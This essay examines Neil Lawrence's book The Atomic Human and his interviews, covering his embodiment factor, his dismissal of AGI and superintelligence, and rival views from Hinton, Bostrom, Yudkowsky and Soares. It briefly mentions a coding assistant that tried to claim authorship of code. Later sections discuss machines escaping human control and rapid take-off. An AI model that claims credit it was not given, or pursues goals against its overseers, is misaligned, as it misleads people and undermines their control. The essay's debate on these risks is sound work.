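# Neil Lawrence's Machine Learning Street Talk interview on "The Atomic Human"

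## The interview, Neil Lawrence and the book

Neil Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. In June 2024 he published *The Atomic Human*, a book for general readers about what artificial intelligence (AI) means for how people see themselves, and he discussed it that year on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written out by a programmer, as in older software. Nearly everything now called AI depends on it. Lawrence has spent his career in the field and does not doubt that it will change how people live. But he thinks that talk of machines surpassing human minds misrepresents both the machines and the people, and draws attention away from the question of who controls the technology.

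### The episode

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is an interview show on AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Its episodes often run well over an hour. According to the show, Tim Scarfe runs it and Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, appears regularly.

Lawrence's name does not appear in the audio titles that Machine Learning Street Talk released up to 5 June 2024, the day before the book came out in Britain. Many of its YouTube videos from the following months have titles that name no guest, such as "Not real reasoning?", so the interview may be among them. The interview's date within the year, its length and the order of its subjects therefore remain uncertain, and the account of Lawrence's views here relies on the book and on his other interviews and talks, most of them from 2024.

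Lawrence has given plenty of interviews. He recorded Futures Podcast's *Why Machines Can't Replace Us w/ Neil Lawrence* (2024) on 2 July, a month after the book's British launch. A 23-minute version of Stephen Sackur's BBC interview followed on 28 August as Metacast's *Neil Lawrence* (2024). The most useful interview on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can) is TechFirst's *AGI* (2024), a 56-minute conversation with the technology journalist John Koetsier from 26 September.

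MLST's other guests that autumn give some idea of the debate Lawrence was joining. In late September the show interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of today's chatbots, who worried that a few big technology companies have too much power. A week later it interviewed Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked towards AGI for decades. According to the show's summary, Goertzel predicted human-level AGI by 2029 and thought superintelligence could follow within a few years. Lawrence largely agrees with Marcus about corporate power but disagrees strongly with Goertzel about AGI.

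### From mechanical engineering to the Cambridge chair

Lawrence came to AI through engineering. In *Neil Lawrence*, a short piece for the magazine of St John's College, Cambridge, Lawrence (2021) recalled a careers test on a school computer that recommended some fifteen types of engineering. He took a degree in mechanical engineering at Southampton, worked on oil rigs, and then became the first doctoral student to work on machine learning at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. This background shows in his later argument, where he tends to analyse an intelligent system as an engineer would an engine, by asking what goes in, what comes out and how fast, and where the bottleneck is.

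His doctoral thesis of 2000, which Christopher Bishop supervised, was on variational inference, a family of methods for problems where the exact probabilities would take too long to work out. These methods adjust a simpler distribution until it is as close as possible to the true one. Much of his later research concerned Gaussian processes, which fit a curve to data and estimate how uncertain the fit is at each point. The University of Cambridge lists uncertainty as a main part of his technical expertise. This work belongs to a different tradition from the one that produced today's chatbots, although the two share a lot of mathematics.

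Lawrence then spent three years at Amazon as a director of machine learning, until 2019. This part of his career matters most for the book because he was working inside a company where automated systems make very large numbers of decisions. In *Skin in the game*, an episode of the investment firm Hg's podcast, he used his Amazon years and a story about a coding assistant that tried to claim authorship to argue that a machine can never stand behind a decision as a person must. Software has nothing of its own at stake, whereas a person who makes a bad decision can lose a job or a reputation.

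He returned to Cambridge in 2019 as the first holder of the DeepMind chair, and he also leads ai@cam, the university's AI programme. ai@cam's *Neil Lawrence* traces his main interest, how machine learning interacts with the physical world, to projects in Africa, where a working model was seldom enough and the team usually had to build everything from data collection to use. Lawrence co-founded Data Science Africa, was the founding editor of a major series of machine learning proceedings, and co-hosted the podcast *Talking Machines*. ELLIS Cambridge's *Neil Lawrence* lists his seat on the AI Council, which advised the British government. The Life Scientific's *Neil Lawrence*, a BBC radio profile, mentions work in film animation and Formula 1 strategy.

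Lawrence is a critic from inside the field, so when he calls a popular idea about AI confused, one can't put it down to ignorance of how the systems work. After more than two decades of building models, he is well qualified to describe what they do. He is less qualified to settle what makes a human life distinctive, which is also a question for philosophers and biologists, or to forecast what machines will be able to do in ten years. Researchers with equally long careers have come to opposite conclusions in such forecasts.

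### Interests to weigh

Lawrence's chair is named after DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and whose founders set out to build AGI. DeepMind funds the chair, but the university employs Lawrence, and a company does not direct a professor's work just by funding the chair. AI Tool Guru's *Neil Lawrence*, an entry in an online directory and not a strong source, therefore puts it too bluntly in saying that DeepMind is paying him to do AI research at the university. Still, the money and the name come from a firm with a large stake in how the public sees AI. Lawrence's research on machine learning systems has also had public money, through a fellowship from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

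If the funding had bought goodwill, I would expect the book to show it, but its main claims are unfavorable to the technology companies. Lawrence dismisses the goal that DeepMind's founders chose for the company, and he counts concentrated control over data and computing, of the kind Google and Amazon have, among the chief dangers. Still, when he tells the public that superintelligence is a muddled idea, he helps any developer that wants to avoid rules against catastrophic risk, whether or not he means to. I would not put much weight on this, since Lawrence also asks for rules, though of another kind, but a reader who fears catastrophic risks more than he does can reasonably take note of it.

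The other tie is commercial and seems to be newer. Slides that Lawrence (2026) showed to Bedford Skeptics in July 2026 include a company, Trent AI, in his contact details, and the Wikipedia article *Neil Lawrence* lists him as its Chief Scientist. Trent AI is not one of the giants that Lawrence criticises. A smaller company can gain from measures that hold the giants back, so his business interest is aligned with his public argument. That is a reason to check what he has said about market power since taking the post against other people's evidence. It has little bearing on the book, which he finished by early 2024.

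### The book

Allen Lane, an imprint of Penguin, published *The Atomic Human* in Britain on 6 June 2024 with the subtitle *Understanding Ourselves in the Age of AI*. PublicAffairs published it in the United States and Canada on 3 September with the subtitle *What Makes Us Unique in the Age of AI*. The American subtitle is bolder because it implies that something does make us unique. Penguin presents the book as an answer to what AI means for human identity, a question it describes as missing from the debate.

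The title comes from the Greek philosopher Democritus, who held that matter can be divided only until one reaches a piece that cannot be cut. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Lawrence applies this idea to human abilities. Each time somebody invents a machine that does something only people could do before, such as arithmetic or chess, it takes a slice off what we had thought of as uniquely human. Lawrence told the University of Cambridge (2024) that the slicing does stop, but that "it stops around our vulnerabilities and our limitations, not our capabilities". What remains is the atomic human. On his account, human intelligence took its shape from coping with death, bereavement, betrayal and the loss of reputation.

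Lawrence locates the human core in vulnerability, so no new feat by a machine can count against his thesis. A program that proves a famous theorem takes off another slice and leaves the core where it was. This protects the thesis from being refuted by new machines, as earlier claims about what computers would never do were, but it also means that progress in AI cannot test it. A sceptic may also accept the thesis and still ask what follows, because an uncuttable remainder could be precious and yet give people no advantage over machines in science, war or business. Nor does the comparison with the atom show that a remainder exists. Democritus assumed that cutting must end somewhere, and Lawrence needs a separate argument that this is true of people. Norman Lewis objected to the book on different grounds in his review for Spiked, urging readers to resist portraits of human beings as fragile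 and limited.

Lawrence makes the case mostly through stories. In the abstract for a lecture at the University of Cambridge's *The Atomic Human* event, he describes the method as a contrast "through history" between machine intelligence and our own, which he calls evolved, locked-in and embodied. The book opens with the Terminator and the Sistine Chapel, two stock images of created beings, and ends with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a spell and cannot stop it. The stories in between cover James Watt's steam engines, gunners of the Second World War and the Apollo moon landings. Lawrence leaves a story and returns to it a hundred pages later, when the reader has something new to compare it with.

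Lawrence draws most on the lives of two people. Jean-Dominique Bauby was a French magazine editor who was left almost completely paralysed by a stroke, with a clear mind and one working eyelid. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when an assistant reading out the alphabet reached the right letter. Claude Shannon was the American mathematician who founded information theory, the study of how much information a message contains and how fast a channel can carry it. In a talk at the Cambridge Alumni Festival, also titled *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence (2024) gave page references to the book for both men. Bauby appears in a dozen separate places between pages 9 and 369, and Shannon on seventeen pages between 10 and 363.

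The two belong together because Bauby's assistant read out the most common letters in French first, starting with E, S, A, R, I, N, so that Bauby waited least for the letters he needed most. This saves time because, in Shannon's theory, an efficient code gives the shortest signals to the most common symbols. Lawrence then describes everyone as locked in, though less severely than Bauby, because we all think far more than we can say or write. On page 368, where he last mentions Bauby, Lawrence also quotes the six-word story often credited to Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". The story contains very little information by Shannon's measure, but it moves readers because they supply the rest from their own lives.

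One reviewer, Brian Clegg, gave the book four stars out of five but disliked its narrative style, and made a comparison with James Joyce that Lawrence was unsure whether to take as a compliment. Lawrence defended the style by saying that popular science usually explains how something works, which suits a settled subject such as how stars form. AI affects human life in ways nobody can yet predict, so he wanted to give readers room to think and the confidence to take part. This fits the book's politics; he told Cambridge that "tech bros" should be one voice among many. The drawback is that the steps of the argument are scattered over more than 350 pages, and a vivid story can distract readers from a step that needed defending. Readers who want only the reasoning will find it sooner in Lawrence's talks, where he compares Bauby, an ordinary person and a computer in a small table of numbers.

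### Three terms

Most of the dispute turns on three terms, and two of them have no agreed meaning.

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In training, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the right prediction more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, creating a product such as ChatGPT.

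Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, whereas a chess program or a spam filter can do only one. Beyond that, definitions differ. Some people count the jobs a system could do. The AI researcher François Chollet, a frequent guest on MLST, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine that had a thousand skills but was slow to learn more would score badly. Two people can therefore agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

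Superintelligence, in the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. The definition doesn't require it to be conscious or resemble a person. Many who worry about superintelligence expect AGI to lead to it, because a machine as good as people at everything would also be as good at AI research, and could help build its successor.

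### Lawrence's three positions

1. Human and machine intelligence differ in kind, because people can communicate only a tiny part of what they think (Lawrence measures the gap with a ratio he calls the embodiment factor) and because they live with vulnerabilities that no machine shares.

2. AGI is "kind of nonsense", as Lawrence told TechFirst, and the superintelligence that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil describe comes from the same misunderstanding of what intelligence is.

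3. The pressing danger lies with a "digital oligarchy", the few companies and people who control data, computing and the systems built on them, and the public should act now to take some of that power back.

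## How Lawrence separates human from machine intelligence

Lawrence gives two arguments that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. The first, which he supports with numbers, is about bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry in a given time. The second is about what people stand to lose. His idea of attention combines both. He told Hg that people have short lives and can share only a little of what is in their heads, so it means something when they give some of their time to an idea, a cause or a company.

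### The embodiment factor

Any intelligence has to predict what will happen around it, which takes computing, and it does better if it can also trade information with others. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, proposed that the balance between these two abilities is fundamental to any intelligence, and he measured it with a ratio:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

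(The paper's abstract inverts the ratio, but the formula and all the figures put computing in the numerator.) An intelligence with a high factor is locked in because it computes far more than it can communicate. At the other extreme, something that could share every thought would hardly be a separate intelligence, and Lawrence compares it to a sensor.

Lawrence assumed that a desktop computer does 10 billion calculations a second and communicates a billion bits a second, which is 10 calculations for every bit. (A bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss.) For a person, he assumed a billion billion calculations a second, a rough estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain, and 100 bits a second, rounded up from a published estimate of 60 for talking or reading. That is 10^16, or ten million billion, calculations for every bit. Lawrence compares the human mind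 to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, and the computer to a go-kart with a small engine and tyres to match.

In *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Lawrence (2018) expressed the ratio for general audiences as the time it would take to communicate everything computed in one second. Bauby needed about two minutes to blink out each word, and worked four hours a day for ten months. Shannon estimated that the average English word carries about 12 bits, so Bauby communicated about 6 bits a minute. A TEDx speaker talking at 160 words a minute communicates about 2,000 bits a minute. Lawrence was still showing the resulting table, unchanged, in July 2026.

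| | Computer | Typical person | Bauby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits communicated a minute | billions | 2,000 | 6 |
| Calculations a second | about 100 billion | a billion billion | a billion billion |
| Time to send one second's computing, as printed | 20 minutes | 5 billion years | 15 trillion years |
| The same, worked out from the rows above | 2 to 20 minutes | about 1 billion years | about 320 billion years |

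The printed human times do not follow from the other figures. At 2,000 bits a minute and one bit per calculation, sending a billion billion calculations would take 500 trillion minutes, or about 950 million years. Sending a minute's computing rather than a second's would take 57 billion years, so a change of unit does not explain the 5 billion figure either. In a 2023 lecture at the University of Oxford, Lawrence first said "a billion years", which fits, and then changed it to 5 billion.

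The two printed times are also inconsistent. Bauby communicated 333 times more slowly than the speaker, so his wait should be 333 times longer, but 15 trillion years is 3,000 times 5 billion. The text of the 2018 talk uses a higher figure for the brain, 16 billion billion calculations a second, which gives 15 billion years for the speaker and 5 trillion for Bauby, so the 15 and the 5 were probably swapped on the slide. The higher figure also looks wrong. Lawrence gave it as the speed of the Met Office's weather computer, but a year earlier he had put the world's fastest machine at about 34 million billion. If he meant 16 million billion, the speaker's wait falls to 15 million years, which would match the caption under the table, "many millions of years".

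The computer's 20 minutes is easier to explain, because it matches a connection that carries 5 billion bits a minute. A gigabit connection carries 60 billion bits a minute and would take under two minutes.

### Checking the inputs

Errors of this size would invalidate most calculations, but Lawrence's argument depends only on the gap being very large, which it is on any reasonable figures.

Lawrence's figure for speech, about 33 bits a second, is good. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded speakers of 17 languages reading aloud and found an average of about 39. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated only about 10 bits a second for human behaviour in general, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. Part of the difference between 33 and 10 comes from counting twelve bits a word,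 which treats each word as if it stood alone. A listener who has followed the sentence can partly predict the next word, and so learns less from hearing it. The lower rate would make Lawrence's waiting times about three times longer.

The brain figure is much less certain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, favoured a range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second, and thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough. Lawrence's 10^18 lies above that range, partly because simulating a brain is harder than matching what it can do. With Carlsmith's lowest number, the speaker's wait drops from a billion years to about 9,500, still far longer than 20 minutes. Lawrence's claim in the 2018 talk that computers "think slower than us" holds up less well today, because a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train large language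 models, does roughly 10^15 calculations a second.

A deeper problem is that the ratio compares all the activity of the neurons with words alone. People have no access to most of that activity, as Lawrence granted in Oxford, where he added that a computer cannot access all of its own computing either. Bauby, by contrast, had language locked in. He composed whole sentences in his head, memorized them and then waited for the alphabet to be read out. By that measure an ordinary speaker is hardly locked in, because most of us talk about as fast as we can find the words. Zheng and Meister's figure also holds for tasks that involve no talking, which suggests that deliberate thought is slow too. Lawrence is right that a brain does far more than its owner can report, but the comparison with Bauby makes this seem more like imprisonment than it is.

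### What people do with a narrow channel

Lawrence argues that because people cannot transmit their thoughts, each of us has to keep a model of everyone else and send only what the other person's model lacks. He illustrates this with a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. You come home to find your partner silent on the sofa. You know that her mother has been seriously ill, so you start making her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she now knows that you know. The scene would be weaker if either of you had spoken.

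The baby-shoes story works in the same way, with only 72 bits in its six words by Lawrence's count. In *R255*, a page for a Cambridge course on narratives in AI, Lawrence extends the idea to social roles. If a parent, teacher or boss behaves roughly as people expect, others need less explanation. Trust matters for a similar reason, since people tell more to those whose aims they share. Lawrence speculates that consciousness may come from the need to understand others and be understood. People also misapply this habit of understanding others when they credit cats, cars and computers with human motives.

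Much of this plausibly explains why conversation depends so heavily on what goes unsaid, but it does not fully explain what makes people special. Lawrence himself says that narrow bandwidth also constrains other animals, and they do not tell stories. Something else must explain why only humans responded to that constraint with language and literature.

### Human analogue machines

In the 2018 talk, Lawrence said that a computer could not understand the depth of the baby-shoes story because it had no model of human life. Any leading chatbot can now explain why the story is sad. Lawrence calls such a system a human analogue machine, or HAM, and explains the idea using the MONIAC, a machine that the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949. It pumped water through tanks and pipes to represent money moving through an economy, and the water behaved enough like money for people to learn from it.

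Lawrence told Hg that a large language model has internal states analogous to states in human heads. The model has formed them from a huge amount of human writing, so it can deal with ideas that people recognise but struggle to define, such as beauty or obscenity. On this view, a chatbot resembles a person in the way the MONIAC resembled the British economy, and is reliable only as far as the resemblance holds.

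In Oxford, Lawrence argued that language models are limited because they interpolate, meaning that they fill in between examples they have seen, and so they cannot predict how people will behave once they have a new tool. He compared them to the German weather forecasters of June 1944. The weather was coming from the west, where the forecasters had few observations, and they missed the break in the storm that let the Allies land in Normandy while Rommel was at home for his wife's birthday.

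That position is hard to defend now. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports having doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. One can define "interpolation" broadly enough to include a new proof, but then the word no longer describes a limit on what machines can do.

The idea of a HAM is useful, but it weakens the bandwidth argument. If people's writing contains what they developed while coping with limited bandwidth, a machine can learn a good deal from that writing without facing the same limit. The embodiment factor may then help explain how human intelligence came about, while leaving open what a machine can learn to do. Lawrence seems to see this. In a passage of the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching programme, he finds in HAMs the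 "first glimpses" of a machine that could fit into human society, and asks how to stop a machine that understands us from manipulating us.

### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, starts from the same asymmetry but draws a more worrying conclusion, that digital intelligence may well surpass ours. He explained why in a 2023 Cambridge lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model, each learning from different material, and then pool the changes to their internal numbers so that every copy has what all of them learned. The copies exchange billions of numbers this way, while a teacher has to use sentences, and Lawrence estimates that a ten-word sentence carries about 120 bits. A person's knowledge also dies with the brain, whereas a company can store a model and run it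 again on new hardware.

Lawrence accepts most of the premises. In 2017 he noted that machines learn inefficiently (AlphaGo had played over 30 million games of Go before it beat the champion Lee Sedol) but make up for it with fast communication and plentiful data. He also said they were "already overtaking us" in many tasks. In his Engelsberg Ideas review, *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, Bryan Appleyard quotes the book as saying that machines "communicate without our restraints" and could therefore come to dominate our lives.

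Lawrence rejects the idea that this would make machines superior versions of us. In Oxford he called it nonsense to talk about a more intelligent human being, because constraints, not capabilities, define a human being. Hinton could agree without weakening his own argument, because a system doesn't have to be a better human to outdo humans at science or persuasion. The bandwidth gap is good evidence that the two kinds of intelligence work differently, but it doesn't protect people from being overtaken, and on that question it favours Hinton.

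Lawrence's argument has limits. Copies can pool what they learn in this way only if they share the same design, and they still need something to learn from. A *Community Insights* summary of one of his talks, published by Founders at the University of Cambridge, describes machines as integrated with each other but isolated from the world, and people as the reverse. The embodiment factor also depends on who receives the output, because a machine's bandwidth isn't high in every direction. A chatbot that answers in English at fifty words a second sends about 600 bits a second, so it is also locked in when it communicates with its users.

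### Vulnerability and judgement

Lawrence's second argument is that people have something at stake in a decision and software does not, because people can die, be betrayed or lose their reputation. He concludes that a machine cannot have full agency, which he thinks requires vulnerabilities shared with others. He rejected his coding assistant's claim to authorship even though it was writing most of the code. He admits that accountability hardly matters for most research code, but it matters a great deal in law, medicine and finance. He reads European data protection law as an attempt to keep a person responsible for such decisions.

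This is a strong argument about responsibility, and it would hold however much machines improved. It is consistent with Lawrence telling Hg that a machine is in many cases better than a person at a particular decision. His further claim about judgement is weaker. The book describes at length how Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, used uncertain intelligence to decide when to invade Normandy, and asserts that AI lacks his capacity for judgement. Publishers Weekly, the American book-trade magazine, complained that Lawrence barely develops the comparison and leaves the meaning of "judgement" "nebulous".

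The complaint is fair. Eisenhower had to estimate the odds, decide what losses were acceptable and answer for the result. Before the landings he drafted a note, in case they failed, taking all the blame. No machine could write a note like that and mean anything by it. But his willingness to take the blame did not improve the weather forecast, and it is unclear whether having so much to lose improved his decision, since fear of disgrace makes some people careful and others timid.

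Forecasting contests now provide some evidence on the first of Eisenhower's tasks. In a line from the book that Appleyard quotes, Lawrence writes that "machines only work because we take away uncertainty". Metaculus tests how well people and AI systems handle uncertainty by having them assign probabilities to future events and scoring them once the outcome is known. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which could easily be due to chance. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

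Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, a bot was leading on 20 August 2026, according to de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. People held second and third place that day, and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

None of these systems can die or feel disgrace, yet they estimate odds about as well as skilled professionals, so estimating odds does not depend on vulnerability. The contests do not test the rest of Eisenhower's problem, because their questions come with rules for settling the answer, and no such rule could have settled how many lives the invasion was worth. Lawrence's argument would be stronger if he limited it to choices of that kind and to who is accountable for them.

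In his Spiked review, *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?*, Lewis (2024) points out that people fly because they built machines to do it. He thinks this habit of getting round our limits is what makes us human. He adds that AI is starting to solve the bandwidth problem, and criticises Lawrence for not addressing this. Lawrence had touched on the issue in 2018, when he asked whether giving people a computer's bandwidth might destroy what it is to be human, but he offered no argument that it would. Lewis's claim that AI is starting to solve the problem is doubtful for now, since people speak or type to a chatbot no faster than before.

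Lawrence and Lewis agree more than the review suggests. Lawrence's own examples of Bauby's memoir, the six-word story and the hot drink all show people working around a limit. But a cat has the same limit and has done much less to work around it, so Lewis is right that a definition of the human has to include what people can do.

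## Whether AGI and superintelligence are coherent ideas

Lawrence accepts that machines beat people at a growing list of tasks. He objects to combining performance on those tasks into one quantity called intelligence, of which a machine could have as much as a person (AGI) or far more (superintelligence).

### The artificial general vehicle

Lawrence told TechFirst that asking what a generally intelligent machine would be is absurd, as is asking what an "artificial general vehicle" would look like without knowing the journey. Someone who wants to get to work and stay healthy needs a bicycle, while someone who wants to photograph the Soviet Union needs a plane that can outrun missiles.

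The book makes the same point with Top Trumps, a card game in which players compare vehicles on measures such as top speed. The Ferrari F40 wins in most categories but loses to a Ford Transit van on carrying capacity. Lawrence and his school friends drew their own cards that won in every category, which made the game dull, and he thinks superintelligence is like one of those cards. He dismisses as "hooey" both Bostrom's definition and Kurzweil's "singularity", the moment when machines become clever enough to design their own successors and escape our control. He was still using the vehicle analogy in *The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2026), a talk he gave in Rome that June.

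The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, give his view some support. They show that no search method beats any other, even blind guessing, when performance is averaged over every possible problem. But nearly all of those problems are patternless noise. The real world has plenty of pattern, and methods that exploit it do better across a very wide range of real tasks. Lawrence made a similar concession when he told TechFirst that there are general principles of intelligence, just as there are wheels, wings and engines for vehicles, and that machine learning would not exist as a field otherwise.

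The vehicle analogy is a weaker objection to Bostrom's definition than Lawrence suggests, because the definition does not need a single scale. Suppose a person scores 5 for chemistry, 7 for persuasion and 4 for programming, and a machine scores 50, 9 and 40. The machine is ahead however we weight the three subjects. Bostrom requires a large lead in virtually all fields, which is demanding but clear.

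So Lawrence needs a reason why no machine could be best at everything. With vehicles, the reason is that carrying capacity adds weight, which reduces speed. For minds, he told TechFirst that planners do better when a task turns out as expected and improvisers do better when it doesn't, and both have to choose their approach before they know. In 2016, when he first wrote about Bostrom's book, he put this in terms of a Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. If people are on that front, nothing can beat us at everything. He suggested that our emotional intelligence may come from our narrow bandwidth, in which case a machine would need the same limit to match it.

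This could be true, but Lawrence gives no evidence that people are anywhere near the front. The human brain had to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and a data centre has neither constraint. When Koetsier, the TechFirst host, described the hope of combining many superhuman components under some general manager, Lawrence compared it to Chitty Chitty Bang Bang, the flying car from the children's film. A flying car is a poor car because it has to carry its wings on the road, but software avoids some of these trade-offs. A program that can call on a chess engine doesn't have to run it while writing a letter, and a company can set one copy to plan and another to improvise, then keep the better result.

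### Decisions and the things that make them

Lawrence also accuses Bostrom and Kurzweil of confusing the intelligence of a decision with an intelligent entity. He can imagine ranking decisions in a given context, but without that context he sees "no easy way" of ranking the entities that make them.

The distinction goes back to Lawrence's 2017 paper, which treated intelligence as a property of an action in a defined context. If two agents have the same goal and the same information, the more intelligent one reaches the goal using less energy or less of some other resource. The direct route is the intelligent way to fetch a ball from over a fence, unless the garden belongs to an angry neighbour, in which case it may be more intelligent to watch first and creep round the side. The paper also uses "an intelligence" to mean an entity that pursues goals, so Lawrence has never fully avoided the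 second sense.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already built a bridge between the two senses in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg later co-founded DeepMind. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Lawrence allows ranking within a given context. In effect, Legg and Hutter repeat that ranking for every computable context and average the results.

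An agent's ranking depends on how the environments are weighted. Suppose there are only two environments, one that takes 2 bits to describe (weight 1/4) and one that takes 5 (weight 1/32). Agent A earns 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, for a weighted total of about 0.21. Agent B earns 0.4 and 1, for about 0.13, so A counts as more intelligent. Swapping the weights makes B win by 0.26 to 0.08. Each description is a program whose length depends on the programming language, and the theory doesn't specify a language. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how much this matters in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". There is also no general way to compute K. Legg and Hutter do refute the claim that an entity's intelligence can't be coherently defined, but Lawrence is right that any such ranking involves a choice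 about which tasks count.

Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made that choice openly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, working memory and vision, taken from the theory behind many modern intelligence tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored just under 60%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The many co-authors include Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of the technology.

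Lawrence had complained to TechFirst that people rarely define AGI, and do so simplistically when they try. This definition isn't simplistic, and it doesn't assume that intelligence is one thing. But it still supports a good deal of his criticism. The equal weights are a convention, and the paper warns that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by having no long-term memory. Lawrence makes the same objection to single numbers, but the paper treats AGI as a useful concept.

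Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, relies less on a scale of intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. A chess program, for example, defends its queen without being afraid of losing it. On their account, a machine that could predict and steer much better than people would be dangerous if it steered towards something we did not want, whether or not it had feelings, a body or anything like a human mind. Soares, like Hinton, can agree with Lawrence's remark to Hg that silicon will never be the same as another human being.

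Lawrence gave a better reply in 2016, when he said that Bostrom's scenarios depend on a "savant idiot", a machine brilliant at everything except recognizing that its goal is stupid. He argued that even the simplest person balances conflicting goals, so a machine obsessed with one goal would not surpass us at everything. Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent may fully understand that people find its goal pointless and have no reason to care. Lawrence treats good values as part of intelligence, which is a reasonable way to use the word, but a highly capable machine without good values would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent.

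### From a distant limit to perpetual motion

Lawrence opposes the idea of superintelligence more strongly now than he did in 2016, when he argued that the singularity would level off, as precision engineering did. People had long used machine tools to make more accurate ones, far surpassing the human hand, but progress slowed as the tools approached physical limits. He expected uncertainty to limit intelligence similarly. If errors in a system double every two days, measuring its starting point a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about twenty days. Bostrom thought the levelling-off would come far above human intelligence. Lawrence tended to agree, though he thought the results would be easier to imagine than Bostrom suggested.

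By November 2025 Lawrence was much harsher. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2025) imagined the carmakers of 1925 all promising a car that needs no fuel, and called the promise of superintelligence "just as silly". In a footnote, he limited this criticism to a "superintelligence singularity". He had also mentioned perpetual motion in 2016, but only as an example of how people discover limits.

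The physics he has in mind is Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Lawrence (2026), in *Information and Intelligence*, gave the minimum as about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The parallel with the fuelless car is real, because any intelligence needs energy. But the physical limit is far beyond the human brain. A one-gigawatt data centre working at Landauer's minimum could erase about 3 × 10^29 bits a second. Even if every calculation erased a thousand bits, it would match the calculation rate of over 300 million brains, using Lawrence's own high estimate of a billion billion calculations a second per brain. Present chips are very far from that efficiency, and calculation alone is not intelligence. But thermodynamics rules out only unlimited intelligence, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that it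 greatly exceed ours.

Lawrence is more careful in his technical work than in his conclusions. In the October 2026 slides, he poses "Same fundamental impossibility?" as a question. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, Lawrence (2026) asked whether one could prove an impossibility theorem for an intelligence that predicts everything, and said he did not know. Even a proof would not settle whether AGI and superintelligence are coherent ideas, because no human can predict everything either, and a machine needs only to predict better than its rivals.

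The argument from many kinds of intelligence does not rule out a rapid take-off either. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of making further progress. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online reply to another of Bostrom's critics, accepts that Bostrom should have considered several kinds of intelligence, each with its own difficulty. It concludes that we should still expect fast progress unless all the kinds that matter for self-improvement hit an obstacle. Whether they will is an empirical question that Lawrence's analogy does not help answer.

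### Who gains from the word

Hg's summary of its interview with Lawrence calls the AGI narrative largely a "marketing exercise". The phrase is Hg's, but Lawrence came close to it when he said that technology bosses are "eminently unqualified" to discuss the subject and have a business interest in owning it. He worries that small firms will conclude their present work is pointless, and that young people will think the future is already taken. Hg gives no date for the interview, but it is probably from December 2025, since the introduction calls the episode a good note to end the year on and Lawrence mentions Claude Code, a programming tool released that year.

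Lawrence had described the mechanism more sympathetically to TechFirst. He said that investors value the big companies on the assumption that they will own AI, so AGI becomes part of each company's story about itself, whether or not the people inside believe it. The companies' market power is a separate matter, but there is good evidence that companies define AGI to suit their business. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI in their contract to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot* (2026) quotes the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, saying "We've achieved AGI", and comments that whether this is true depends almost entirely on the definition.

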